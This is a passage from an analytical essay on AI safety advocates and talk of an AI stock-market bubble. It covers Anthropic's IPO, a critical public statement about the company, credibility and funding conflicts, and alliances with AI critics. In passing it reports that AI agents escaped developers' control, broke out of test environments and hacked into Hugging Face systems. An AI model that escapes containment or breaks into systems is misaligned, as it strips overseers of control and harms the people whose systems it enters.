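| Alan Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech, December 1996 | The opinion of the head of the Federal Reserve | S&P 500: 0.6% | The index passed its old level within three weeks and doubled by March 2000 |
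| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | A Chinese company had built a strong model cheaply | Nvidia: 17% | The shares rose 9% the next day but took until June to recover fully |
| *The GenAI Divide*, August 2025 | Most companies surveyed had earned nothing from AI | Nasdaq: 1.5%; Nvidia: 3.5% | The Nasdaq set a new record within a month |

Greenspan's speech is the purest example of opinion, and it shows how little an opinion can move markets. The Dow fell more than 2% in the first half hour of trading but recovered most of that by the end of the day. Even this reaction may have had little to do with his view of share prices. Greenspan, unlike any AI safety group, could raise interest rates, so investors had to consider whether he was about to.

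DeepSeek gave investors a factual reason to sell Nvidia's shares, since Nvidia might sell fewer chips if developers could train good models with far fewer than people thought. The fall wiped out about $590 billion of Nvidia's value, a record for one company in one day. But DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and had published the low training cost of the model underneath it in December. Investors sold only after a weekend in which DeepSeek's app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart and was widely discussed. So the spread of the story mattered as well as the fact, much as Shiller would expect. The fall in Nvidia's shares still didn't slow construction. Within two weeks, Google's parent company and Amazon had both announced that they would spend more in 2025 than in 2024.

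*The GenAI Divide*, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, falls between fact and opinion. It found that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, but relied on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects. Many journalists blamed the report for the fall in AI shares on August 19, but nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and traders were nervous about an upcoming speech by the head of the Federal Reserve.

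These cases exaggerate the power of talk, because people remember the warnings that came just before a fall and forget the hundreds that didn't. Still, investors seem to respond much more to evidence about costs and revenue than to opinions that prices are too high. The sell-off on December 4, 2026, after OpenAI's disappointing revenue figures, fits this pattern.

Advocates may therefore move markets more through their ordinary work than through talk of a bubble. If a research group shows that a new model can help people build weapons, and lawmakers respond by restricting it, the developer will earn less and its shares should fall. That fall would be a side effect of the group telling the truth about something it understands.

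### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety organized and published the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build AI that can improve itself, despite warning that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control." It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. It ends by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urging people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

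The Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), links the timing to the coming share sale. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the Center objected to Anthropic presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages. The Center also objected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development on its own if necessary, which it did in February, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

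The signatories agree on little else. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields medalists in mathematics, Gary Marcus, the leaders of PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

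Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said the company was "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or add protections. The Center accuses Anthropic of weakening that policy.

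The statement does not mention a bubble, the share price or Anthropic's profits. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signers, published a longer criticism the next day as So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He argues that a company that takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it feel it has to. This complaint about Anthropic's conduct would be just as strong if the shares were cheap. An investor who cared only about money might take the statement as a reason to buy, since the first company to build self-improving AI could become enormously valuable. So the statement warned investors about what they were buying, but it did not encourage the bubble narrative.

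### Why the later fall proves nothing

Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on Friday, November 20, two days after the statement appeared, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*. The rest of the evidence doesn't support the idea that the statement caused the fall.

Investors showed little sign of alarm when the statement came out. Anthropic set its offer price that day, above the range it had proposed, and the first public trade the next day was 34% higher, at $111.50. The shares then slipped but still closed well above the offer price.

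Shares fell across the whole AI industry that Friday. Nvidia and its rival AMD, which the statement does not mention, each lost more than 13%. Reuters attributed the gloom to fears that AI spending was not paying off quickly enough, political obstacles to data centers, and turmoil among Nvidia's leaders. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that investors already had most of these worries when Anthropic set its price, and also mentions rising interest rates. The fund manager Robert Pavlik told Reuters that he didn't think investors saw anything "inherently wrong with the company".

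Economists usually measure the effect of an announcement by comparing a company's shares with those of similar companies just before and just after it. That is impossible here because Anthropic's shares were not trading before the statement. Comparing Anthropic with other companies on the Friday gives contradictory answers. It did better than the chipmakers, but Amazon and Microsoft had each lost less than 1% when Reuters checked during the day, while Anthropic was down about 10%.

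By early December the shares had reached record highs, although far more people had signed by then. The statement may still have had a small effect. But Friday's fall was about 100 times as large as the effect of a gloomy newspaper column, so an effect as small as the column's would have been impossible to distinguish from the effects of other causes.

### Is a tiny effect worth the cost?

Advocates could answer that even a tiny chance of causing a crash is worth taking if a crash would greatly reduce the danger from AI. A simple formula can test this:

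net effect = (change in the chance of a crash) × (benefit − harm) − cost to credibility

Suppose that a thousand prominent people talk of a bubble and together raise the chance of a crash by one percentage point, which is an average of one in 100,000 each. Suppose also that a crash would save 8 million lives on average by making extinction slightly less likely, but that the recession would kill 500,000 people. A crash would then save a net 7.5 million lives on average, and each person's contribution would save an average of 75, which seems well worth the effort of a few interviews.

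But suppose the same advocate is also trying to get Congress to pass a safety law that would reduce the danger by the same amount, saving 8 million lives. If talking about share prices makes lawmakers take the advocate a little less seriously, and the law's chance of passing falls by one in 10,000, the expected loss is 800 lives. Subtracting that from the 75 lives gained leaves a net loss of 725 lives.

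These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on how high the stakes are. If extinction is a hundred times worse than the example assumes, the crash and the law both become about a hundred times more valuable. The result depends on whether the advocate's words affect the market more than they affect the advocate's reputation. In this example, bubble talk does more harm than good if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than about one in 107,000. Most advocates spend their careers building influence with lawmakers, researchers or the public, and have almost none with investors. A famous investor who also feared AI would have influence with investors but little with those other groups.

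The first half of the formula may also be smaller. If the advocate is unsure whether a crash would reduce or increase the danger, the expected benefit might be only 800,000 lives instead of 8 million. Subtracting the 500,000 deaths from the recession leaves 300,000, and multiplying that by one in 100,000 gives an expected gain of three lives.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. It covers only whether a crash happens, but talk might instead make a crash come earlier or go deeper. It assumes that every voice adds the same small amount, although a market full of borrowed money may be so fragile that one more voice sets off a wave of selling. Advocates could gain credibility rather than lose it if they turn out to be right, or the loss could fall on other safety groups that never mentioned a bubble. The formula also counts only results, so someone who thinks it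 is wrong to deceive investors, or to harm savers as a means to an end, would object even if the total were positive.

### Where opinion ends and manipulation begins

An advocate who sincerely says that AI shares are overpriced is not breaking the law. In the United States, the main rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids people to misstate important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, or to leave out facts that listeners need in order not to be misled. A speaker breaks the rule only if they meant to deceive or, in most courts, were extremely reckless. In a 2015 case about share offerings, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong.

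Saying "I think Anthropic is worth half its current price" is therefore lawful if the speaker believes it. But "Anthropic is hiding $50 billion in losses" is a statement of fact, and someone who invents it to make investors sell may be committing fraud. Courts have applied the rule to false statements meant to influence investors even when the speaker did not trade. An opinion can also mislead, for example if an advocate falsely claims to have studied a company's accounts to make the opinion seem more trustworthy.

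The legal danger is much greater for someone who has bet that prices will fall. A short seller might borrow a share and sell it for $100. If the price drops to $70, the short seller buys a share back, returns it to the lender and keeps $30, minus fees. Short selling is legal, and short sellers have exposed real frauds. But spreading false rumors to profit from such a bet is a classic form of manipulation, known as "short and distort".

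Even an honest opinion about a share can create legal trouble if the speaker hides a financial bet on it. Under European Union law, a person commits market manipulation by taking a position in a share, giving an opinion about it in the media, and profiting from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. American law has no rule quite so direct, but prosecutors can argue that a hidden bet made the statement misleading. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against an investment adviser that had bought shares shortly before recommending them and sold them when the price rose, without telling its clients.

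Listeners need to know about a speaker's bet because it changes how much they should trust the speaker. An advocate who warns about a bubble may be trying to protect savers, slow AI or make money, and might use the same words in each case. Remmelt handled this well by publishing the terms of his $25,000 bet on an AI crash, so readers of his arguments could see what he stood to gain. A safety group that secretly shorted Nvidia and then called AI a bubble would risk a lawsuit, and if the bet became public, AI companies could dismiss the group's warnings about extinction as part of the same scheme.

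## What bubble talk does to advocates' credibility

A crash could damage AI safety advocates' reputations even if they had never commented on share prices. Many of them became known for predicting that AI would advance quickly, and much of the public would take a crash as proof that it had not. Talking about a bubble beforehand could reduce or increase the damage, depending on what the advocate says and how prices then move. Advocates also have a financial problem, because much of the money for AI safety comes from people who own shares in AI companies.

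### Why policy experts are overexposed

Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that one piece of bad news could badly damage the reputations of AI policy experts. Their common message has been that AI will be bigger than the mainstream expects, and policymakers began to listen because AI kept beating expectations. To protect that message, the experts avoided pessimistic remarks in public and kept citing the most impressive evidence, including the sums that companies were investing. If investment falls, a senator could cite the drop as evidence that AI doesn't matter, and experts who had treated investment as evidence of AI's importance would find it hard to object.

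Suppose, with invented numbers, that the senator thinks there is a 60% chance that the expert is right about fast progress. She also thinks a crash is 60% likely if progress is slow, but only 5% likely if it is fast. If a crash comes, her confidence in the expert's view should fall from 60% to 11%. If the expert had convinced her in advance that a crash was 30% likely even with fast progress, it should fall only to 43%, so the expert would lose much less trust.

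Leicht predicts that after a crash, experts who have urged policymakers to take AI seriously would lose credibility, because policymakers keep memos and meeting notes and will compare them with what the experts say now. He thinks AI developers are most at risk, since they made the boldest predictions to the largest audiences.

A crash would also reduce support for policies that promote AI. Governments have given the industry faster permits and other special treatment on the promise of economic and military strength. Environmentalists, copyright holders, labor unions and critics of big technology companies lost many of the fights over these policies, and a crash would let them argue that officials had acted on a fantasy.

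A crash would make laws against catastrophic AI risks harder to pass, because they make most sense to people who expect very powerful AI. Such laws already have few natural allies because, in Leicht's account, the American right dislikes regulation and the left doubts that the technology will be as powerful as Silicon Valley claims. A crash would strengthen the left's doubts without reducing the right's dislike of regulation.

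Finally, he predicts that populist campaigns against AI would become more attractive. Politicians who wanted a crackdown could dismiss the experts as people who had fallen for a bubble, and then pass whatever measures were popular.

Leicht wants careful policy made with expert advice, but not every advocate does. A group that wants to stop data centers might welcome it if promoting AI became unpopular, and Remmelt hopes to build a movement from the same angry groups that worry Leicht. But losing support for laws against catastrophic risks would hurt nearly all advocates. Angry voters might ban a local data center because of its electricity use without caring whether the next model can escape human control.

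Leicht sees one possible benefit in a small crash. Policymakers tend to judge AI by the products they can buy, although some of the greatest dangers may come from systems that companies use only internally. A small crash could lead policymakers to consider those dangers separately from the products, provided that serious experts still had their credibility afterward.

### Would advocates deserve the blame?

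Todd similarly predicted in 2024 that after a crash, opponents could brand people who had warned about AI as alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and that new AI laws would be harder to pass for some years. He did not think this reaction would be rational, since even if AI share prices halved, his view of how much effort AI safety deserves would barely change. He also worried about a spiral in which lost funding hurts morale, leading to infighting that attracts hostile press coverage.

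A critic within effective altruism thinks the blame would be partly fair. The movement looks for the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Writing in late 2025, the critic hoped that a crash would make the movement question its belief that human-level AI was near, as a financial scandal in 2022 had made it question its choice of donors. The critic feared that forecasters might instead reinterpret their predictions until they came out right, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil has done, or keep moving the date, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving cars.

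The critic's view of the technology now looks wrong. The post described generative AI as having little practical use for businesses, a year before OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. The complaint about evasions is stronger. Someone who moves a prediction of human-level AI from 2027 to 2029 may be learning from new evidence, but should be able to say what that evidence is. One reader replied that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within a decade would justify the movement's work on it. That is a good defense of the spending, but it doesn't excuse a speaker who told the public that the chance was 90%.

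### Six ways a prediction can turn out

An advocate can predict a bubble, deny that there is one, or do neither, and a crash may or may not follow. The table gives the likely effect of each combination on trust in the advocate. These are judgments based on the arguments above, since nobody has measured the effects.

| What the advocate said | What happens | Trust among policymakers | Trust among the public |
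|---|---|---|---|
| "AI is a bubble" | Crash | Rises on economics, but some conclude that the danger was hype too | Rises, unless savers think the advocate wanted the crash |
| "AI is a bubble" | No crash | Falls slowly, as each year passes without one | Changes little, because most people forget |
| "AI is not a bubble" | Crash | Falls sharply, because the denial is on record | Falls sharply, because the advocate sounded like the industry |
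| "AI is not a bubble" | No crash | Rises slightly at most, because many banks said the same | Hardly changes |
| Neither | Crash | Falls somewhat, because predictions of fast progress sound like a denial | Falls a little, mainly among people who confuse advocates with AI companies |
| Neither | No crash | Does not change | Does not change |

Denying a bubble is the worst choice. If the advocate is right, hardly anybody notices, and if prices crash, opponents can quote the denial for years. Predicting a bubble seems better, but a correct prediction shows lawmakers only that the advocate understands share prices, not that the advocate understands biological weapons. Lawmakers may also think the crash has made the issue less urgent.

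A bubble prediction without a date also can't be proven wrong, because the advocate can always say the crash is still coming, and policymakers know this. A date makes the prediction more useful, but the advocate will probably get the date wrong. Altman has himself suggested that there is a bubble. Leicht interprets this as an attempt to have quotes to point to after a crash, and thinks policymakers see through it.

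Staying silent about a bubble protects an advocate less than it seems to. Someone who has spent three years telling Congress that AI will transform the economy may look foolish if share prices collapse, despite never having mentioned them. Todd thought it helpful to be on record that a crash was possible. In 2024 he put the chance that Nvidia's shares would lose more than half their value within a year at about 15%, based on the prices of options (contracts that let investors insure against a fall). A reader who used a different measure got about 5%. By citing either number, an advocate can say that a crash could happen without predicting one, which is what the senator in the example needed to hear.

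### What false alarms do to trust

Tornado warnings are the best-studied case of how people respond to false alarms. In the United States, around three in four warnings used to be false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado deaths and injuries in places with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after they accounted for factors such as the tornado's strength. People who had heard more false alarms were apparently slower to take shelter.

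*False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), a survey by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, found that people who thought their local tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter next time. This applied both to false alarms and to tornadoes that came without a warning. Denying a bubble before a crash is like failing to warn of a tornado.

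The effect of false alarms isn't always large, however. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, with advice from a computer that sometimes recommended salt unnecessarily. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Volunteers followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost.

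For advocates, this suggests that one failed bubble prediction would do limited harm and a habit of them would do more. It also supports giving probabilities, as Todd did. But people in tornado country can see whether dozens of warnings were right, while nobody can check a warning of human extinction until it is too late. Listeners may therefore judge advocates by predictions that are easy to check, such as those about share prices, which even specialists often get wrong.

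### The reaction to GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people in Washington lost faith in AI progress for a while. Users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but got a modest improvement on OpenAI's other recent models, along with usage limits and a faulty system for choosing which version answered each question. The release was an early test of Leicht's theory, because people quickly generalized from their disappointment with one product to AI as a whole.

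Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, declared in a post that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). He meant the prediction that one model would improve itself so quickly that it left all the others behind. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) quotes the post at greater length. In it, he pointed out that the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking each other, and he agreed that they were improving strongly. But he also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself" (quoted in Transformer, *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*).

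Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, warned that officials might now see less need to prepare for powerful AI, although GPT-5 was exactly on METR's existing trend for the length of tasks that AI can complete. In *GPT-5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten, a Washington policy expert, who said that "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him what would happen now that the model was a failure, though Kasten didn't think it was. This is anecdotal, but it matches what policymakers were asking Leicht at the time.

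The disappointment seems to have changed conversations more than policy. The *Financial Times* cited analysts who thought Washington had stopped worrying about AGI and turned to selling American chips and models around the world. Mowshowitz answers that the government had chosen that course months earlier, for example by making a deal to build data centers in the United Arab Emirates, so GPT-5 gave officials a new argument for what they were already doing. Less than eight weeks after GPT-5's release, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

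Some of the blame went to AI companies rather than safety advocates. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* accuses chief executives of selling investors a vision they know is out of reach, and suggests that this could amount to securities fraud. That fits Leicht's view that developers have the most to lose. But it does little to help advocates, because readers who no longer believe in AGI have no reason to fear it.

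### The sell-off of November 2026

The autumn of 2026 tested whether falling share prices would have the same effect. Between October 6 and November 20, the Nasdaq fell 17.9% and the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, by Bomey's figures. *Anthropic’s IPO Bust Deepens $4 Trillion AI Wipeout on Wall Street* (Lang and Goldfarb, 2026) reports that Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in the last week of that period alone. If a crash discredits warnings about AI, some sign of it should have appeared by early December.

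Interest in AI risk was already high when the sell-off began. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that interest surged in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. In October, campaign groups that favor AI safety were gaining ground. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation and started with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives, disclosed no new donations for the previous quarter.

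The interest seems to have survived the fall in prices. In the worst week of the sell-off, Altman told a *New York Times* conference that the race between AI developers was "a bad thing" and that the moment called for more caution, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Lawyers were filing new suits against AI companies over systems that had escaped their developers' control, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). The press also worried about the financial system and the wider economy, as in NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026), but this did not visibly replace worry about the technology.

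This is weaker evidence against Leicht than it looks. Two weeks is a short time, prices soon recovered much of their losses, and several of these signs come from people who were already worried about AI. A survey of congressional staff, using the same questions before and after the sell-off, would be more convincing.

More importantly, it was hard to believe that AI had stalled, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis became public on November 20, 2026, the day Nvidia's shares fell 14%. In August 2025, people had doubted AI's progress, but share prices held up fairly well. Leicht's theory is most worrying for a crash that comes during a real or apparent slowdown, and neither episode tested that.

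A crash may also hurt advocates' credibility less now than it would have when Leicht wrote. In 2025 they relied heavily on forecasts, which a crash can make look silly. By late 2026 they could point to events that a crash wouldn't undo, including agents that had broken out of test environments and lawsuits over them.

### How AI wealth pays for AI safety

Many advocates have at least an indirect financial interest in whether AI is a bubble, which makes their views on the question harder to trust. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the largest funder of AI safety work. Its founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook, invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

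Anthropic's share sale has greatly increased the money at stake. The company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it adds shares when employees donate theirs. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

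The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average. If that total includes the founders' shares, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, but Pollard reports that many cannot sell or donate most of the rest until the spring.

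Until then, the size of the windfall depends on the share price. The founders' pledge was worth about $100 billion at the stock's low in late November and about $163 billion at the close on December 3. The difference is nearly eight times what Coefficient Giving has ever distributed.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Pollard describes hopes that it will fund global health, animal welfare and direct payments to poor families, and at least one founder plans to donate to a government savings program for children. But even 2% of the founders' pledge would be more than $2 billion, enough to transform a field of small nonprofits. A group that hopes for some of it has a reason to want Anthropic's share price to stay high.

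### The lesson of 2022

AI safety groups have already seen their donors' wealth collapse once. In early 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX started a charitable fund with AI among its main causes, and by September the fund had committed about $160 million. FTX went bankrupt in November, after falling cryptocurrency prices exposed a shortfall in its accounts, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. The fund's entire staff resigned, and many groups never got the money it had promised them.

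Open Philanthropy could not simply fill the gap, because shares in Facebook's parent company lost almost two-thirds of their value that year. Open Philanthropy had already cut its planned support for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programs, from $500 million to $350 million that summer. After FTX failed, it paused most new grants for work on the long-term future, including AI safety, while it decided how much more selective to be.

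Cryptocurrency and Facebook have little to do with each other, but their prices fell together, as risky investments often do. Todd expects risky investments to fall together in an AI crash too, so donors who have sold their AI shares might still have less to give. AI safety also depended more on AI wealth than it seemed to in 2022. FTX and its sister company had put about $500 million into Anthropic, a stake that the bankruptcy managers sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

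A crash could cut a safety group's budget by shrinking its donors' wealth. Suppose a donor has 80% of their wealth in AI shares and provides 70% of a group's budget. If AI shares fall by half, the donor loses 40% of their wealth. If the donor's grants shrink in proportion, the group loses 28% of its budget.

### Mission hedging or divestment

Donors can defend owning AI shares as mission hedging, which means investing in what they fear so that they have more money to fight it if it grows. Faster AI progress would increase the danger and probably the value of the shares, while slower progress would leave donors with less money but also less need for it.

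The strategy can make sense even if AI shares are a worse investment on average. Suppose a donor with $100 million thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely and can choose between the following results, which again use invented numbers.

| Investment | Value if progress is fast | Value if progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $200 million | $20 million | $110 million |
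| Mixed portfolio | $120 million | $120 million | $120 million |

If a dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast as when it is slow, the AI shares do about 29% more good on average than the mixed portfolio. But if fast progress leaves too little time for money to help, a dollar might instead do three times as much good when progress is slow. In that case the mixed portfolio does almost twice as much good as the AI shares.

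One reader of Todd's post urged donors to divest (sell their AI shares) and compared them to climate campaigners who own oil companies. The reader objected mainly that rising share prices would bias donors, who would find reasons to delay selling, to believe that the danger is still years away, and to think a pause in AI development impossible. Another reader suggested holding the shares in a charitable fund, so that the donor could not profit personally. The first reader replied that a donor would still enjoy the prospect of giving away a billion dollars, and so would still want AI companies to succeed.

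Tuna and Moskovitz took a step of this kind in 2025, when they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it, according to a spokesperson cited by Pollard. That removes the suspicion that they want to get richer, but by the critic's argument the other bias remains, because a higher share price still means more money for causes they care about.

Todd was uneasy about the bias but thought divestment too expensive. He estimated that AI companies made up about 5% of the stock market in 2024, and he expected their share to pass 50% if transformative AI arrived. AI shares would then do ten times as well as the overall market, and a donor who owned none would miss about 95% of an AI investor's gains. He thought climate campaigners who sold their oil shares gave up no comparable gains.

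That argument is weaker in 2026, because AI companies already make up about half of the S&P 500 by the Bank of England's count. The Bank counts more companies as AI companies than Todd did, so its figure is not directly comparable with his. But companies that make up half of an index can at most double their share. A donor with an ordinary index fund therefore already has a large hedge, and gains less than before by adding AI shares. Selling every AI share would still be costly if Todd is right about the technology.

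In the example above, where money does the most good if progress is fast, owning AI shares as a hedge stops being worthwhile if the resulting bias makes the donor spend the money about 23% less effectively. A donor could lose that much by refusing to fund the campaigns that most threaten AI companies' profits. One reader wondered whether buying the shares speeds up AI, and the critic conceded that this mattered less than bias and bad publicity.

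### Did groups stay silent for fear of losing money?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has reportedly said that some groups privately supported the MisAnthropic Statement but did not sign it because they feared losing funding. If so, donors' holdings in Anthropic are already affecting what advocates say in public. The claim is plausible because many safety groups depend on a few donors with ties to the company. Hendrycks would also have heard why people refused to sign, since his center helped organize the statement.

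The claim is about private conversations and is still unconfirmed. The groups concerned have an obvious reason not to come forward. A group that declines to sign may also have several motives at once, such as needing Anthropic's permission to test its models or thinking the statement is unfair. And a group may fear losing a grant even if no donor has threatened to withdraw it.

Hendrycks has also had ties to the industry, as a safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to a profile in Time. He told Time that he saw competitive pressure as the largest risk and wanted xAI's systems to be as safe as possible. His role at xAI does not make his claim false, but a reader who discounts the views of groups funded by Anthropic's shareholders has similar reason to be cautious about the views of an adviser to its rival.

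### Biases in both directions

Advocates funded by donors who hold AI shares have a reason to deny that there is a bubble. The reason is probably social pressure rather than a wish to keep prices up, since a small nonprofit can't move the market and presumably knows it. A researcher who calls Anthropic overvalued is telling donors that they are less wealthy than they appear, and may soon have to ask those same donors for a grant. Avoiding the subject is safer, but people who avoid it for long enough may stop thinking about it clearly.

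But owning AI shares does not prove that someone is biased. People who expect AI to become enormously valuable have good reason to buy the shares, so the belief may have come before the investment. Todd had about half of his stock market investments in AI companies when he warned that their shares might crash.

An advocate who bets against AI has the opposite problem, with a reason to welcome weak sales and belittle new models. The bet can also lose a lot of money. Someone who sold borrowed Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 would have been down about $38 a share by December 3. A loss like that puts pressure on a person to find reasons why the price must soon collapse. Since the bet pays only if AI companies do badly, the advocate would usually have the least money when AI was advancing fastest.

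A smaller bet could reduce bias by offsetting what a group already stands to lose in a crash. For example, if the group that would lose 28% of its budget in a crash has a budget of $10 million, it could buy options that would pay about $2.8 million if AI shares fell by half. It would then have roughly the same amount to spend after a crash, minus the cost of the options, and little financial reason to hope for either outcome. The group would have to disclose the options, and its opponents would probably still report that an AI safety charity was betting on a crash.

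## Whether to ally with critics who call AI overhyped

Many people already talk about an AI bubble, and most of them think warnings of extinction are part of the hype. Some of these critics support laws that AI safety advocates also want. Campaigning with them would bring in new supporters, but it would also associate advocates with people who say the danger is imaginary.

### What the critics want

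In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer asks lawmakers to stop assuming that AI is about to transform the economy. Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He argues that language models will never stop producing falsehoods, because they generate plausible text whether or not it is true. He considers fears of mass unemployment as speculative as fears of extinction, and thinks many companies that blame layoffs on AI would have cut the jobs anyway. He thinks the real threat to workers is a crash, and has written a report on how to avoid bailing out AI companies when it comes.

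Scherer's theory of bubbles makes him an awkward ally for safety advocates. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he borrows four warning signs from a book by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch: companies that work only on the new technology, uncertainty about how it will make money, many inexperienced investors, and a strong story. As a sign of inexperienced investors, he cites Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares rose 600% when it announced a move into AI computing. He gives most attention to the story, and calls the AI story the most seductive of any bubble. If he is right, anyone who tells the public that AI will soon change everything is helping to inflate the bubble, even if they mean it as a warning.

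McNamee mainly wants AI companies to be held accountable for the damage they have done. He thinks that AI agents broke anti-hacking laws when they got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that the companies responsible were at least negligent. He also blames chatbots for contributing to suicides and a school shooting. He suspects that language models are a dead end but believes AI may one day be transformative, so he disagrees with safety advocates partly about when that might happen.

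Ed Zitron writes a technology industry newsletter with nearly 115,000 subscribers. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) calls language models interesting and sometimes useful for small tasks, but finds their cost inexcusable. When he tries to imagine what they will do in a year, his answer is "the same thing, I guess?" He earns his living from the newsletter and a podcast, and sells long guides to the AI bubble, so he has a financial interest in the question, as do donors with Anthropic shares.

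Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, go further. According to Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), their 2025 book *The AI Con* describes AI as elaborate autocomplete and talk of existential risk as a scam. Critics on the left who agree with them would rather campaign against surveillance, data theft, and bad working conditions for the people in poorer countries whose labor AI depends on.

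Pull the Plug, a British grassroots movement against the harms of AI, is closer to the safety advocates. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the group, Jones (2026) mocks predictions of extinction but accepts that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. He wants AI companies to be more open about their data and models, and he wants regulation based on democratic consensus, with citizens' assemblies to help people make informed decisions.

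### The criti-hype argument

Many of these critics accuse safety advocates of criti-hype, a word that Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined in a 2021 essay. It means criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it. Vinsel was writing mainly about outside critics who believed companies' boasts and presented them as dangers. A critic might accept, for example, that a social media company can control what its users think, and object only to the control. The company would lose some goodwill, but advertisers would hear that its product works.

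Applied to AI, the argument usually combines four claims:

1. People who warn of extinction greatly exaggerate what AI can do.
2. The exaggeration makes AI companies look more valuable.
3. It distracts the public from the harm that AI already does.
4. People in the industry spread the warnings for these reasons.

Vinsel's argument does not depend on the fourth claim, because criticism from someone who hates a company can still help it. That claim became much more prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Within days, the British writer Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who predict extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely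 important and deserves enormous investment. By late October, Jones was defining criti-hype as exaggerated *self*-criticism and complaining that, when somebody announces a new catastrophe, he can't tell whether it is real or an IPO is coming.

### Do the warnings exaggerate, and do they sell?

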